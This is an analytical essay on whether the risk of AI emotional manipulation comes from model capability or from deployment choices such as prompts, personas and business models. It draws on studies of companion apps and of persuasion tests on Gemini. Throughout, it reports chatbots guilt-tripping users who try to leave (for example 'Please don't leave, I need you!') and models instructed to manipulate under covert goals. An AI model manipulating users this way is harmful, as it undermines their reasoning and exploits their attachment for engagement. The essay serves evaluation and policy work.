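# Does the risk of emotional manipulation by AI come from what models can do or from how they are deployed?

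## What emotional manipulation by AI is, and the two views of where the risk comes from

Emotional manipulation by AI is influence that works on feelings such as guilt, fear or attachment to bypass a person's reasoning. Much of the concern is about companion chatbots, which companies offer as friends, partners or confidants. In an experiment reported in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a user types "I'm going to head off now" and the chatbot replies "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The chatbot's reply came from the same paper's audit of companion apps already on the market.

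The line makes leaving feel unkind without giving the user a reason to stay. One view is that the danger comes from the people behind the app, who built a companion, found an audience for it and earn more when conversations run long. The other is that it comes from the technology, because a program can now produce such a sentence at the right moment for a particular person, and later programs will probably do it better. People disagree about which explanation matters more, and the answer depends in part on what counts as manipulation.

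### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" for any influence on a belief or an action that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is a type of manipulation that plants a false belief. Much manipulation involves no falsehood. For example, someone who knows that a partner still feels guilty about last week can bring it up truthfully during an unrelated argument.

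Coercion is not persuasion because it leaves no acceptable alternative. A manager who threatens to fire anyone who goes home on time is coercing the staff. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish coercion from manipulation because a coerced person decides knowingly, while a manipulated person does not fully understand why they acted. Nudging, a term from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, means arranging a choice so that people lean one way, without forbidding any option or changing the incentives much. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level is nudging. Susser and colleagues consider a nudge manipulative when it is hidden and exploits a weakness.

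These distinctions are clearer in theory than in conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites solid evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden, which makes the companion's plea a disputed case. Susser and colleagues say that it does. On their account, an open guilt trip is coercion if the target cannot resist it, and if the target can resist, they are giving in to a bad reason rather than being manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2026) raises the difficulty that people often call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulation, even though these are hard to miss. The entry sorts most theories into accounts of manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds serious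 problems with each as a complete definition.

The plea arguably counts as manipulation even on the stricter account. Susser and colleagues imagine smokers learning that the alcohol lobby paid for the graphic warnings on cigarette packets, hoping to get smokers to drink instead. The smokers would rightly feel manipulated because the purpose of the warnings had been hidden from them. Users of a companion app that earns money from longer conversations are in a similar position if they believe the plea comes from affection. El-Sayed and colleagues also hold that AI systems have no emotions or bonds, and if that is right, "I need you" is also untrue.

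Intention is a harder criterion to apply to chatbots. Susser and colleagues require that someone hide the influence on purpose, and a chatbot may have no purposes. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that definitions that require an intention to trick suit the fraudster who uses AI as a tool, but fit badly where manipulation emerges from the system without anyone planning it. The encyclopedia entry describes such a case, in which an algorithm tests variations of an app, keeps those that hold users' attention, and ends up with tactics that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would call the result "manipulation-like", while others would fault the designer for carelessness. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the problem by defining manipulative *outputs* in terms of their likely effect on the reader. This is the workable choice for chatbots,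 since researchers can examine transcripts but not motives.

### What makes it emotional

An appeal to emotion can be rational. Fear can alert people to danger, and ignoring it may lead to a worse decision. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Noggle proposed a test that later writers still use. Beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation, and a manipulator tries to move them away from those ideals. For example, guilt suits a person who has broken a promise but not one who is closing an app.

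The philosopher Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, whose work El-Sayed and colleagues draw on, distinguishes influence that bypasses reason from influence that counters it. The target never notices the first kind, while the second works by stirring up a feeling the target is aware of. The guilty goodbye mostly counters reason, because the user knows they want to log off but feels bad enough to stay.

This test is somewhat harder to apply to health warnings. King, in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026), a post for the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, contrasts an AI model that gives facts for a medical decision with one that uses fear to press a person into an ill-informed and harmful choice. Those two cases are easy to classify, but a truthful photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet is harder, because it may tell the smoker nothing new and still work through fear and disgust.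 The photograph still passes Noggle's test, because smoking is dangerous and fear is an appropriate response. It also passes the test of Susser and colleagues, since anyone can guess why the picture is there.

But a chatbot delivering the warning could select the most frightening true facts about a disease and repeat them to a user who has already mentioned being anxious about their health. Each statement would be true, but the user would soon be more afraid than the danger warrants. El-Sayed and colleagues list both cherry-picking and fear-inducing messages for anxious people among the routes to manipulation. A true message can therefore still be manipulative. It matters at least as much whether the fear is in proportion to the danger, and nobody has a precise way to measure that.

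A comforting chatbot that its users enjoy is harder to classify. A lonely man might talk every evening to a companion chatbot that keeps track of his day and replies sympathetically. Comfort alone doesn't meet the definition of manipulation, which requires that the comfort be likely to shape a belief, preference or action. According to the encyclopedia entry, playing on the emotions in drama seems not to be wrong at all. A user who knows he is talking to software may be in much the same position as a theatre-goer.

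The comparison with a play is limited because a play does not ask individual members of the audience to stay behind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of human-like AI, warns that once people see a system as a friend or partner, its apparent concern can influence them. Enjoying the interaction doesn't rule out manipulation, because charm is a standard manipulative tactic. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) offers a better test: whether the influence undermines the user's deliberation in a way the user can't see, and tilts the result towards the system, its designers or a third party. By that standard, the evening's comfort is fine, but "please don't leave" probably isn't. It remains unclear whether slow attachment counts as manipulation, since a companion may lead a man over several months to prefer its company to other people's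 without sending a single objectionable message.

### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish between process harm and outcome harm. Process harm occurs when influence bypasses or overrides a person's reasoning, regardless of the result. Outcome harm occurs when that person or someone else ends up worse off, such as by becoming poorer, ill or cut off from friends. On their account, manipulation always involves process harm and rational persuasion never does, but both can cause outcome harm.

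Honest persuasion can cause harm without bypassing anyone's reasoning. For example, a person might accept good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Or an AI system might make a sound case for a healthier diet to someone who then develops an eating disorder.

Manipulation can also leave a person better off. The encyclopedia entry describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Many philosophers would still call the friend's act *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that the manipulation counts against it even though something weightier counts in its favour, and that an honest way of helping her would have been better.

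The companion's plea often belongs to this second group, since a user who stays two minutes longer out of guilt has lost very little. A standard limited to serious damage, such as the ban on manipulative AI in the European Union's AI Act, may not cover it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, gives two reasons to examine the process anyway. Testers can observe manipulative tactics before a product is released, and the tactics may predict how much people are actually influenced. When Akbulut and colleagues assess outcomes, they include some that fall short of serious damage, partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large one across a society. El-Sayed and colleagues add that outcomes depend heavily on the person, since advice to count calories helps one user and endangers another who is already underweight.

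Susser and colleagues count an attempt as manipulation only if it influences someone, whereas Akbulut and colleagues treat the attempt itself as a harm worth measuring. If a chatbot pleaded constantly with users who ignored it, Susser and colleagues would not call this manipulation, but Akbulut and colleagues would still count the pleading as a harm.

### From training to product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which companies build and release a chatbot. Developers first collect and clean the data. Next, in pre-training, they train the model on huge amounts of this text and other material for weeks or months, and it acquires a broad command of language and general knowledge. The text presumably includes many love letters, quarrels and tearful goodbyes, so the model can very likely imitate them.

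Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers may train it further on examples of the answers they want. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, often based on which ones people prefer. The same starting model could end up giving brisk or clingy replies, depending on what developers reward.

Developers combine a model with a chat window, filters, web access and other parts to make a system that most people can use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on models such as GPT-5. The company that runs the product, which may not be the one that trained the model, usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see. These might include an instruction to play a devoted partner who hates goodbyes. The company also decides whether the app remembers earlier conversations and sends notifications,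 how it makes money, and who it is for. The same model may help accountants with spreadsheets in one product and keep fifteen-year-olds company at night in another. After release, developers gather feedback from users and adjust the system, sometimes with further training.

Replies that make users feel guilty for leaving could originate at nearly any of these points. A developer might unknowingly reward them, a product manager might ask for them outright, or a model playing a lover might imitate how lovers tend to write in its training data.

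### The two views

McDermid, Jia and Habli, in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), call safety "downstream" when engineers assess a system in its context of use, as they assess a self-driving car for particular roads and speed limits. "Upstream" safety concerns what a model could do regardless of how it is used.

The deployment view holds that the risk of emotional manipulation depends mainly on how a company configures, rewards and markets a system, and on which users get it. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), argue more generally that trying to make a model that nobody can misuse is like trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. In its strongest form, the argument about emotion is that "please don't leave" is harmless in a tool for writing novels and harmful in an app for lonely teenagers, though both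 may use the same model. People chose the instructions, the rewards and the audience, and could choose differently. A very capable model in a careful product may therefore be safer than a mediocre one in an app that depends on how long people use it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* takes this view of manipulative farewells in companion apps, which it calls a design choice.

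The capability view is that the risk depends mainly on how persuasive a system can be, so the threat itself changes as systems become more capable. One basis for this view is what El-Sayed and colleagues find new about conversational AI. A chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply, work in small steps over a long acquaintance, and take part in far more conversations than any human staff could review. If those abilities improve, every deployment becomes riskier at once, including well-intentioned ones, because a careless instruction that used to produce a clumsy guilt trip now produces an effective one. Fraudsters and propagandists gain the same abilities, most easily from open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain without being bound by a company's product policy. A sufficiently capable system might even manipulate people in pursuit of some other goal, without anyone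 having intended it. Google DeepMind (2025) formally recognised this concern by adding a threshold for models with powerful manipulative capabilities to its frontier safety framework, the rules by which it tests its models for dangerous abilities and responds to what it finds.

People on both sides can accept the same facts. A manipulative plea reaches a user only if a model can write it and a product lets it through. They disagree about which of these affects the level of risk more. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, favors neither view in general. It argues that some precautions make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that telling them apart takes skill.

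Legislators have to specify what a rule regulates, such as products or models. Product rules can govern what a companion app does when a user says goodbye, who may use it and how it makes money. They cover apps that run on old, weak models, but do little about a private individual who downloads a model and trains it to make emotional pleas. Model rules can require tests before release and extra safeguards above a certain level of persuasive ability. They bind developers before their models are used in thousands of apps, but miss cheap companion apps whose models are well below that level.

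## Where capability ends and deployment begins

To decide whether to regulate models or products, legislators need to know what each contributes to a manipulative conversation, but a transcript doesn't show this. If a chatbot makes a user feel guilty about logging off, the model may be unusually good at making people feel guilty, it may try so often that it sometimes works, or the user may be easily hurt that evening.

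### Capability, propensity and efficacy

A model's capability is what it can do when someone tries to make it do so. Its propensity is how often it behaves that way under given conditions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model can have a capability without the matching propensity, such as a model that knows how to explain bioweapons but refrains. Similarly, a model that could write a highly effective guilt trip might go for months without writing one. Testers measure capability by trying to draw out the behavior, for instance by asking for the most hurtful goodbye the model can produce. They measure propensity by setting up realistic conditions and counting how often the behavior occurs.

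The same model can be used in very different products, and its propensity to manipulate depends on the setting, so a single score for how manipulative it is would mean little.

Efficacy is how far an attempt at influence changes what people believe or do, so measuring it requires testing on people. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the work of the UK government's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) argues that this sets influence apart from a skill such as coding, which testers can mostly judge from the model's answers. Influence also depends on the user, the length of the conversation and the context. Automated tests can detect a persuasive argument, but Gausen considers randomised trials with human participants the best way to measure its effect.

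Official bodies have started to use these distinctions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for tests of dangerous capabilities, including psychological manipulation, and separate tests of propensity to judge how likely those capabilities are to cause harm. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, warns that a model with unremarkable general scores may still be risky because of its propensities, deployment context or scale of use.

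The European Union's voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models is a compromise between focusing on capability and focusing on deployment. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must consider propensities and factors such as human oversight when they look for risks, but they must base the tiers that determine whether a risk is acceptable on capabilities. The code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, applies to models rather than systems, but asks developers to consider the software that others may build the model into.

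### Sorting the layers

As a rough test, a layer of a product is a deployment choice if the company could change it while keeping the same model.

| Layer | What it mainly changes | Who decides | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale (size and training effort) | Capability | Developer | Capability |
| Post-training | Capability and propensity | Developer, or anyone who retrains an open-weight model | Disputed |
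| System prompt | Propensity | Company running the product | Deployment |
| Persona | Propensity, and how users take the replies | Company, sometimes the user | Deployment |
| Memory | What the system can use about a person | Company, sometimes the user | Deployment, with some dispute |
| Business model | What the company has reason to encourage | Company | Deployment |
| Audience | Efficacy and the harm done | Company, through marketing and age limits | Deployment |
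| Access | Number of conversations, and who can alter the model | Developer | Deployment until the weights are public |

Most of these factors are easy to classify as capability or deployment. Scale and access are harder. Scale is also a choice, since somebody decided to pay for it, but changing a product can't undo it. Access starts as a deployment choice, but a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

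Memory meets the test for a deployment choice, but it also changes what a chatbot can do. A chatbot that can bring up last week's quarrel seems likely to affect attachment differently from one that can't. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and gave the chatbot access to earlier conversations in only some cases. Participants clearly noticed the memory. It made them slightly more inclined to see the chatbot as a friend, but had no effect on most of the other outcomes. A month of short chats may be too little for a shared history to build up.

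Post-training is hard to classify as either capability or deployment. A company decides how to do it, just as it decides what goes in the system prompt, and can train the model for warmth, accuracy or sales. But post-training changes the model's parameters, so the result is strictly speaking a different model, and its new behavior carries over to every product that uses it. Post-training can also change what the model is able to do. Gausen reports that the institute used it to make small and open models as persuasive as the leading ones.

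It makes sense to classify post-training by its effect. Training that makes a model better at changing minds when asked raises its capability, while training that makes it flatter users more often changes its propensity. One round of training can do both. This is a problem for both views. Proponents of the capability view tend to watch the largest models, but post-training can make a small model dangerous. Those who favor the deployment view tend to assume that a bad choice affects only one product, but a choice made in post-training carries over to other products that use the model.

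Even the swap test gives unclear results in some cases. Kirk and colleagues changed their chatbot's behaviour with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it runs. This is a deployment choice because the stored parameters don't change, but a steering vector is much harder for a user to override through conversation than a prompt is.

### An illustration with invented numbers

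A simple formula shows how the pieces combine:

expected harm = conversations × propensity × efficacy × harm per success

Here propensity is the share of conversations that contain a manipulative attempt, and efficacy is the share of attempts that work. Harm is in arbitrary points, where one point is about as bad as a wasted evening. The made-up numbers below describe a small companion app that often pleads with its users, and a general assistant that rarely manipulates anyone but has an enormous number of users, some of whom ask about money or medicine.

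| Per month | Companion app | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 200,000 | 300,000,000 |
| Propensity | 30% | 0.1% |
| Efficacy | 10% | 2% |
| Harm per success | 1 point | 5 points |
| Expected harm | 6,000 points | 30,000 points |

Each product successfully manipulates someone 6,000 times a month. The assistant does five times as much harm in total, but the average conversation with the app is 300 times as harmful. A regulator worried about society as a whole would start with the assistant, and a parent would start with the app.

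Halving any factor in either column halves the harm, and setting any one to zero removes it. So no single factor is *the* cause, and the harm can't be divided among them, just as a field's area can't be divided into a part due to its length and a part due to its width.

We can still ask which factor varies most. Between these two products, the number of conversations differs 1,500-fold and propensity 300-fold, while efficacy differs only fivefold. These differences seem to favor the deployment view, but they come from comparing two products in the same month. If the app instead kept its persona, prompt and users for three years and only replaced its model with a more persuasive one, all of the change in harm would come from the model. I suspect much of the disagreement between the two views arises because one side mostly compares products and the other mostly compares years.

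A factor may vary enormously and still be outside the control of the app's owner and the model's developer. The owner could rewrite the system prompt this afternoon. The developer could retrain the model, which takes longer but affects every product built on it. Neither can make users less lonely, although the owner could stop advertising to lonely people.

The formula also assumes that the factors are independent, and they may not be. Suppose that half of the app's conversations are with lonely users, on whom 18% of pleas work, and half are with others, on whom 2% work. The average is still 10%. If the chatbot pleads in 30% of conversations with both groups, it succeeds 6,000 times, as before. If it pleads in 50% of conversations with lonely users and 10% of the rest, its overall propensity is still 30%, but it succeeds 9,200 times, so multiplying the averages would understate the harm by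 about a third.

Evidence is mixed on whether capability and propensity are linked. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if they had dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safe behaviour under pressure. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a single model, warns that unsafe propensities tend to emerge unpredictably as models grow. Both could be right if safety sometimes changes unexpectedly with scale rather than steadily improving or worsening. Neither work is about emotional manipulation, but a company that upgrades its model would be unwise to assume that the new one will guilt-trip users at the same rate.

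### One model under different instructions

Akbulut and colleagues' experiment is the most useful for this question because it measured propensity and efficacy separately. Their nine studies, with 10,101 people in total, covered every combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). All nine used Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro.

Participants first marked their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read six information cards, which leaned towards one side. The others discussed the subject with Gemini for at least five exchanges. In both chat conditions the researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as turning the person against police use of live facial recognition. In one condition they also used the system prompt to instruct the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other they left such tactics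 out of the system prompt and instructed the model not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

Afterwards, participants marked their opinion again and faced decisions that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake a real bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two food supplements and could trade their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

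To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model search Gemini's replies for eight manipulative cues, such as false urgency. They did this only for public policy, where they had checked the method. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the covert goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and the maligning of other groups.

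These percentages are rough. The automated judge was correct about 95% of the time on clear examples, but on a set of difficult ones it matched human raters only 57% of the time. Even so, misjudged borderline cases probably don't explain a gap of more than three to one.

The efficacy results look different. The table shows the share of people who changed their minds in the direction of the cards or the model, calculated from Akbulut and colleagues' published counts. "Switched" covers people who started on the opposite side and crossed the midpoint. "Strengthened" covers people who started neutral or on the same side and moved at least half of the remaining distance.

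| | Cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy, switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance, switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health, switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

On public policy, both chat conditions persuaded more people than the cards did, but the two chat conditions did not differ significantly from each other. The instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues but hardly changed how many people were persuaded. Petition signing followed the same pattern, at about 40% in each chat condition and 34% after reading the cards. Donations did not differ significantly between any of the conditions.

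In finance, the model's instructions significantly affected whether people strengthened their views, but not whether they switched them. Chatting with the model also made people eight to ten percentage points more willing to stake their bonus, whichever instructions it had.

The results for health differed from the others. The model was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening a preference when it had only the covert goal. When instructed to manipulate, it was better than the cards at getting people to switch, and better than the goal-only version on both measures of belief. Neither version changed what people did with their bonus.

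I doubt that manipulation works better on health than on politics, though one could conclude that from the results. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that built-in safeguards on health topics may have made it stilted. People rated it as more knowledgeable and more helpful when it was instructed to manipulate, but the instructions may simply have made it talk more freely. The health cards were also stronger competition, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

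The researchers then checked which cues were correlated with belief change. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to do so where it maligned some group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the user. No cue was significantly correlated with behaviour. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already refusing to change their mind. But they don't support the idea that emotional pressure made Gemini persuasive.

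Results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either of the other countries. Indian participants were more ready to sign, pay or seek advice in the policy and health studies, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often.

### What each view can take from the experiment

The result on cues is very direct evidence for the deployment view. With the same model, a change in the system prompt more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies. The researchers also ran simulated conversations in which a language model played the participant. In one version, Gemini had no side to argue and only had to help the participant decide. Cues appeared in 1.9% of its replies in that version, compared with 22.3% when it had a covert goal and 64.5% when it was instructed to manipulate. The effects on people also varied widely between subject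 areas and countries, and King concludes from this that success in one domain does not predict success in another.

Supporters of the capability view can cite the other half of the results. A model that was told not to deceive, and was never told to manipulate, still changed many people's minds about policy and money. A company that deleted every manipulative line from its prompts would lose little of that influence. If later models argue better, they will presumably be more influential under the same careful prompt.

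That argument is weaker for emotional manipulation than for influence in general. The experiment counted everyone who changed their mind, including people who accepted a good argument, which is rational persuasion. It also tested only one model, so it cannot show whether a stronger one would have changed more minds. Participants discussed rail policy or index funds with a model they had no relationship with. Akbulut and colleagues did not test companionship or romance, where an appeal to guilt could draw on the user's relationship with the model.

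In both chat conditions, the experimenters also set a goal that the participants didn't know about. Setting a hidden goal is itself a deployment choice, and a fairly sinister one. The 8.8% is therefore closer to what a company might get by telling a chatbot to sell something without telling it how, and doesn't measure how often Gemini manipulates people of its own accord.

### Conversations without a goal

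*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examines what models do when nobody has asked them to persuade. Five models answered questions taken from four Reddit forums, which covered marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult topics. Simulated users replied in 15 styles, from argumentative to tearful. The 6,000 conversations included a comparison set in which the models had instructions to be persuasive.

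Of 7,657 replies written without such instructions, 7,654 contained at least one persuasive technique. The list of techniques includes giving reasons, so this is less alarming than it sounds. Logical appeals appeared in 69% of replies, and framing (presenting information from a particular angle) appeared in 34%. Most of this is rational persuasion, or close to it, and a chatbot that avoided all of it would be useless. Poungpeth and colleagues also caution that finding a technique in a message doesn't show that the message persuades anyone.

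Encouragement appeared in 53% of replies in the mental-health conversations, compared with 20% overall, and compliments, affirmation and appeals to positive emotions were also more common. A kind friend would talk this way, but such replies could also confirm a harmful belief or make it easier to put off seeing a doctor. The users' style of replying made little difference to the overall mix. A company that markets an unchanged model as emotional support will therefore get more emotional replies because of what its users bring up. Audience affects propensity as well as efficacy, which is another reason not to treat the factors in the formula as independent.

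The models also differed in the appeals they used. Qwen3 appealed to positive emotion 11 percentage points more often than average, while Claude Sonnet 4 used logical appeals 9 points more often than average. Poungpeth and colleagues attribute such differences to training data and post-training, and conclude that persuasive habits are not an inevitable feature of the technology. This fits the view that the risk comes from deployment, if post-training counts as deployment.

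When instructed to be persuasive, the models used even more logic and framing. They invited the user to reflect in only 4% of replies, down from about 21%. This change can matter even without appeals to guilt or fear, because a user who gets fewer chances to stop and think is easier to steer.

The audit also compared the models with 372 popular comments by Reddit users on the same questions. Only 63% of the comments contained a persuasive technique, a smaller share than for the models' replies, but this difference may not mean much because chatbot replies tend to be long, which leaves more room for techniques of every kind. The difference in the types of technique is more informative. By default, the models appealed to negative emotions less often than the Reddit users did, and only the Reddit users made threats.

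### Deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking

The UK AI Security Institute divides influence differently. Gausen describes three abilities: deception, or deliberately misinforming a user; persuasion, or directly convincing someone to believe or do something; and relationship-seeking, or encouraging users to treat the system as a social partner, for example by mirroring their emotions. They often occur together. A system may lie to persuade someone, or use the trust it has built to persuade them more effectively. The companion that says "Please don't leave, I need you!" is arguably doing all three.

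Akbulut and colleagues mainly tested persuasion, in conversations too short for much of a relationship to form. Testing relationship-seeking requires longer studies. Relationship-seeking is also better described as a propensity than a capability, because almost any current chatbot can claim to have missed you, but chatbots differ in how often and how strongly they do so.

Kirk and colleagues used their steering vector to vary how relationship-seeking one open-weight model, Llama-3.1-70B, was, making five versions that ranged from cold and formal to intensely friendly. Attachment was highest with the moderately friendly version and lower with the friendliest, whose displays of emotion and claims of lived experience seem to have put people off.

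In the formula's terms, raising propensity can lower efficacy. A company that toned down an overly clingy companion might make it more effective. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they became more relationship-seeking each year. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the neutral setting to the one that produced the most attachment.

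The number of conversations can also vary. After a month, people who had talked to the friendlier versions scored about six points higher on a 100-point scale of how inclined they were to seek AI companionship in future than people who had talked to the colder ones. A single conversation had no such effect.

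## The argument that deployment decides the risk

The argument that deployment decides the risk has three premises. First, people respond emotionally even to very weak systems, so a system doesn't need much capability to affect them. Second, changing a system's design changes its effect on people, even when its capability stays the same. Third, companies can change their designs. If all three are true, the safety of a product depends on what a company decides to do with its model.

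Experiments support the premise about design fairly well. The premise about companies is less secure because it depends a good deal on what their competitors do.

### What a weak system can do

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that held typed conversations in English. The program scanned each sentence for keywords, picked the one with the highest rank, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. One rule replaced "I am" with "How long have you been" and kept the words that followed, so "I am very unhappy these days" became "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" If the program found no keyword, it usually printed a remark that would suit almost anything.

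The best-known version, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly lets the patient talk. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because patients accept a therapist who seems to know nothing. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the request has a purpose, and credits the listener with knowledge and insight that come entirely from the patient.

In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum recalled how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with his program DOCTOR. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that short exposures could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) reproduces these passages and warns that later writers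 have often confused the secretary with the "young lady" whose conversation he published. Archived drafts of that conversation differ from the printed version, which suggests that he tidied it up.

This story is weak evidence about manipulation. It is based on one man's recollections, and nobody measured anything. The secretary may have wanted privacy for the same reason people don't like being watched while they write in a diary. ELIZA also had no goal to steer her towards. The story does support the claim that people get emotionally involved with very simple software, and emotional manipulation can build on that involvement.

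ELIZA also shows how much a persona matters. The DOCTOR script was data, separate from the program, and with other scripts the same program conversed in Welsh or German. Weizenbaum noted that it performed best when users were first told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. In today's terms, much of the effect came from deployment choices. According to *The Limits of Computation*, a scholarly article on his work, he had already proposed in 1962 to measure the success of a seemingly intelligent program by the share of observers it fooled, multiplied by how long they stayed fooled. That measure depends on the observers at least as much as on the program.

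Better evidence that people treat weak systems socially comes from how they end conversations. De Freitas and colleagues searched chat logs for 60 common ways of saying goodbye. Users of Cleverbot, a chatbot that has been online since 2008, said goodbye in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations. The rate was 11.5% for Flourish, a wellness companion built on a modern language model. For both, goodbyes were more common in longer conversations. Clearly, people don't need an advanced model to feel that leaving without a word would be rude. The comparison doesn't show that older chatbots get more courtesy, because the two groups of users probably differed in many ways.

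People can form similar attachments to simple toys. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) compares AI companions to the Tamagotchi, a handheld toy from 1996 with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Children and adults became attached to it even though they knew it wasn't alive.

### One goodbye, six replies

De Freitas and colleagues collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six companion apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the user's messages for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers classified the replies. The share that were manipulative was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish.

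The 37.4% average repeated in the press excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the figure to 31.2%. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette (*‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 2025) that the number was much larger than his team had anticipated. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the chatbot would suffer, demanded an answer or hinted at something the user would miss. In about one in eight, the chatbot role-played holding the user back.

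The goodbyes came after only four exchanges, so the replies seem to be the apps' normal behaviour rather than something that develops over a long relationship. The audit doesn't show how the apps treat someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

The audit doesn't show that good design explains the gap between PolyBuzz and Flourish. The apps may run on different models, in which case the comparison doesn't hold capability fixed. Even if they all ran on the same one, Flourish differs from the others in its purpose, persona and business model at once, and the audit can't separate the effects of these. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a social purpose written into its charter, and at the time of the audit it sold no premium extras. It gave no manipulative replies in 200 trials, which could have happened by chance even if its true rate were about 1.5%.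 That rate would still be far below those of the other apps.

Chai doesn't fit the simplest financial explanation, that apps manipulate users because of how they make money. It carried advertising and sold premium extras, as PolyBuzz and Talkie did, yet its rate of manipulation was less than a quarter of theirs. The choice of character may matter too. The researchers talked to popular characters picked at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and Character.ai advertises millions of characters made by its users. A possessive boyfriend character written by a hobbyist would probably object to a goodbye whatever the company had intended, though the company still decides whether to host the character.

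The follow-up experiment is a much cleaner test because the model stayed the same. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent one of three prewritten goodbyes, and the researchers randomly varied Jessie's reply, using lines from the audit. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. The table shows what they did on average. Its last column comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read one of these replies from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

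| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

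All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the plain goodbye did. Because people were assigned replies at random, this is strong evidence that a design choice can change behaviour while the model stays the same. The result also supports the premise about weak systems better than ELIZA does, because the manipulative line was a fixed sentence, identical for everyone in the group, that a program from 1966 could have printed.

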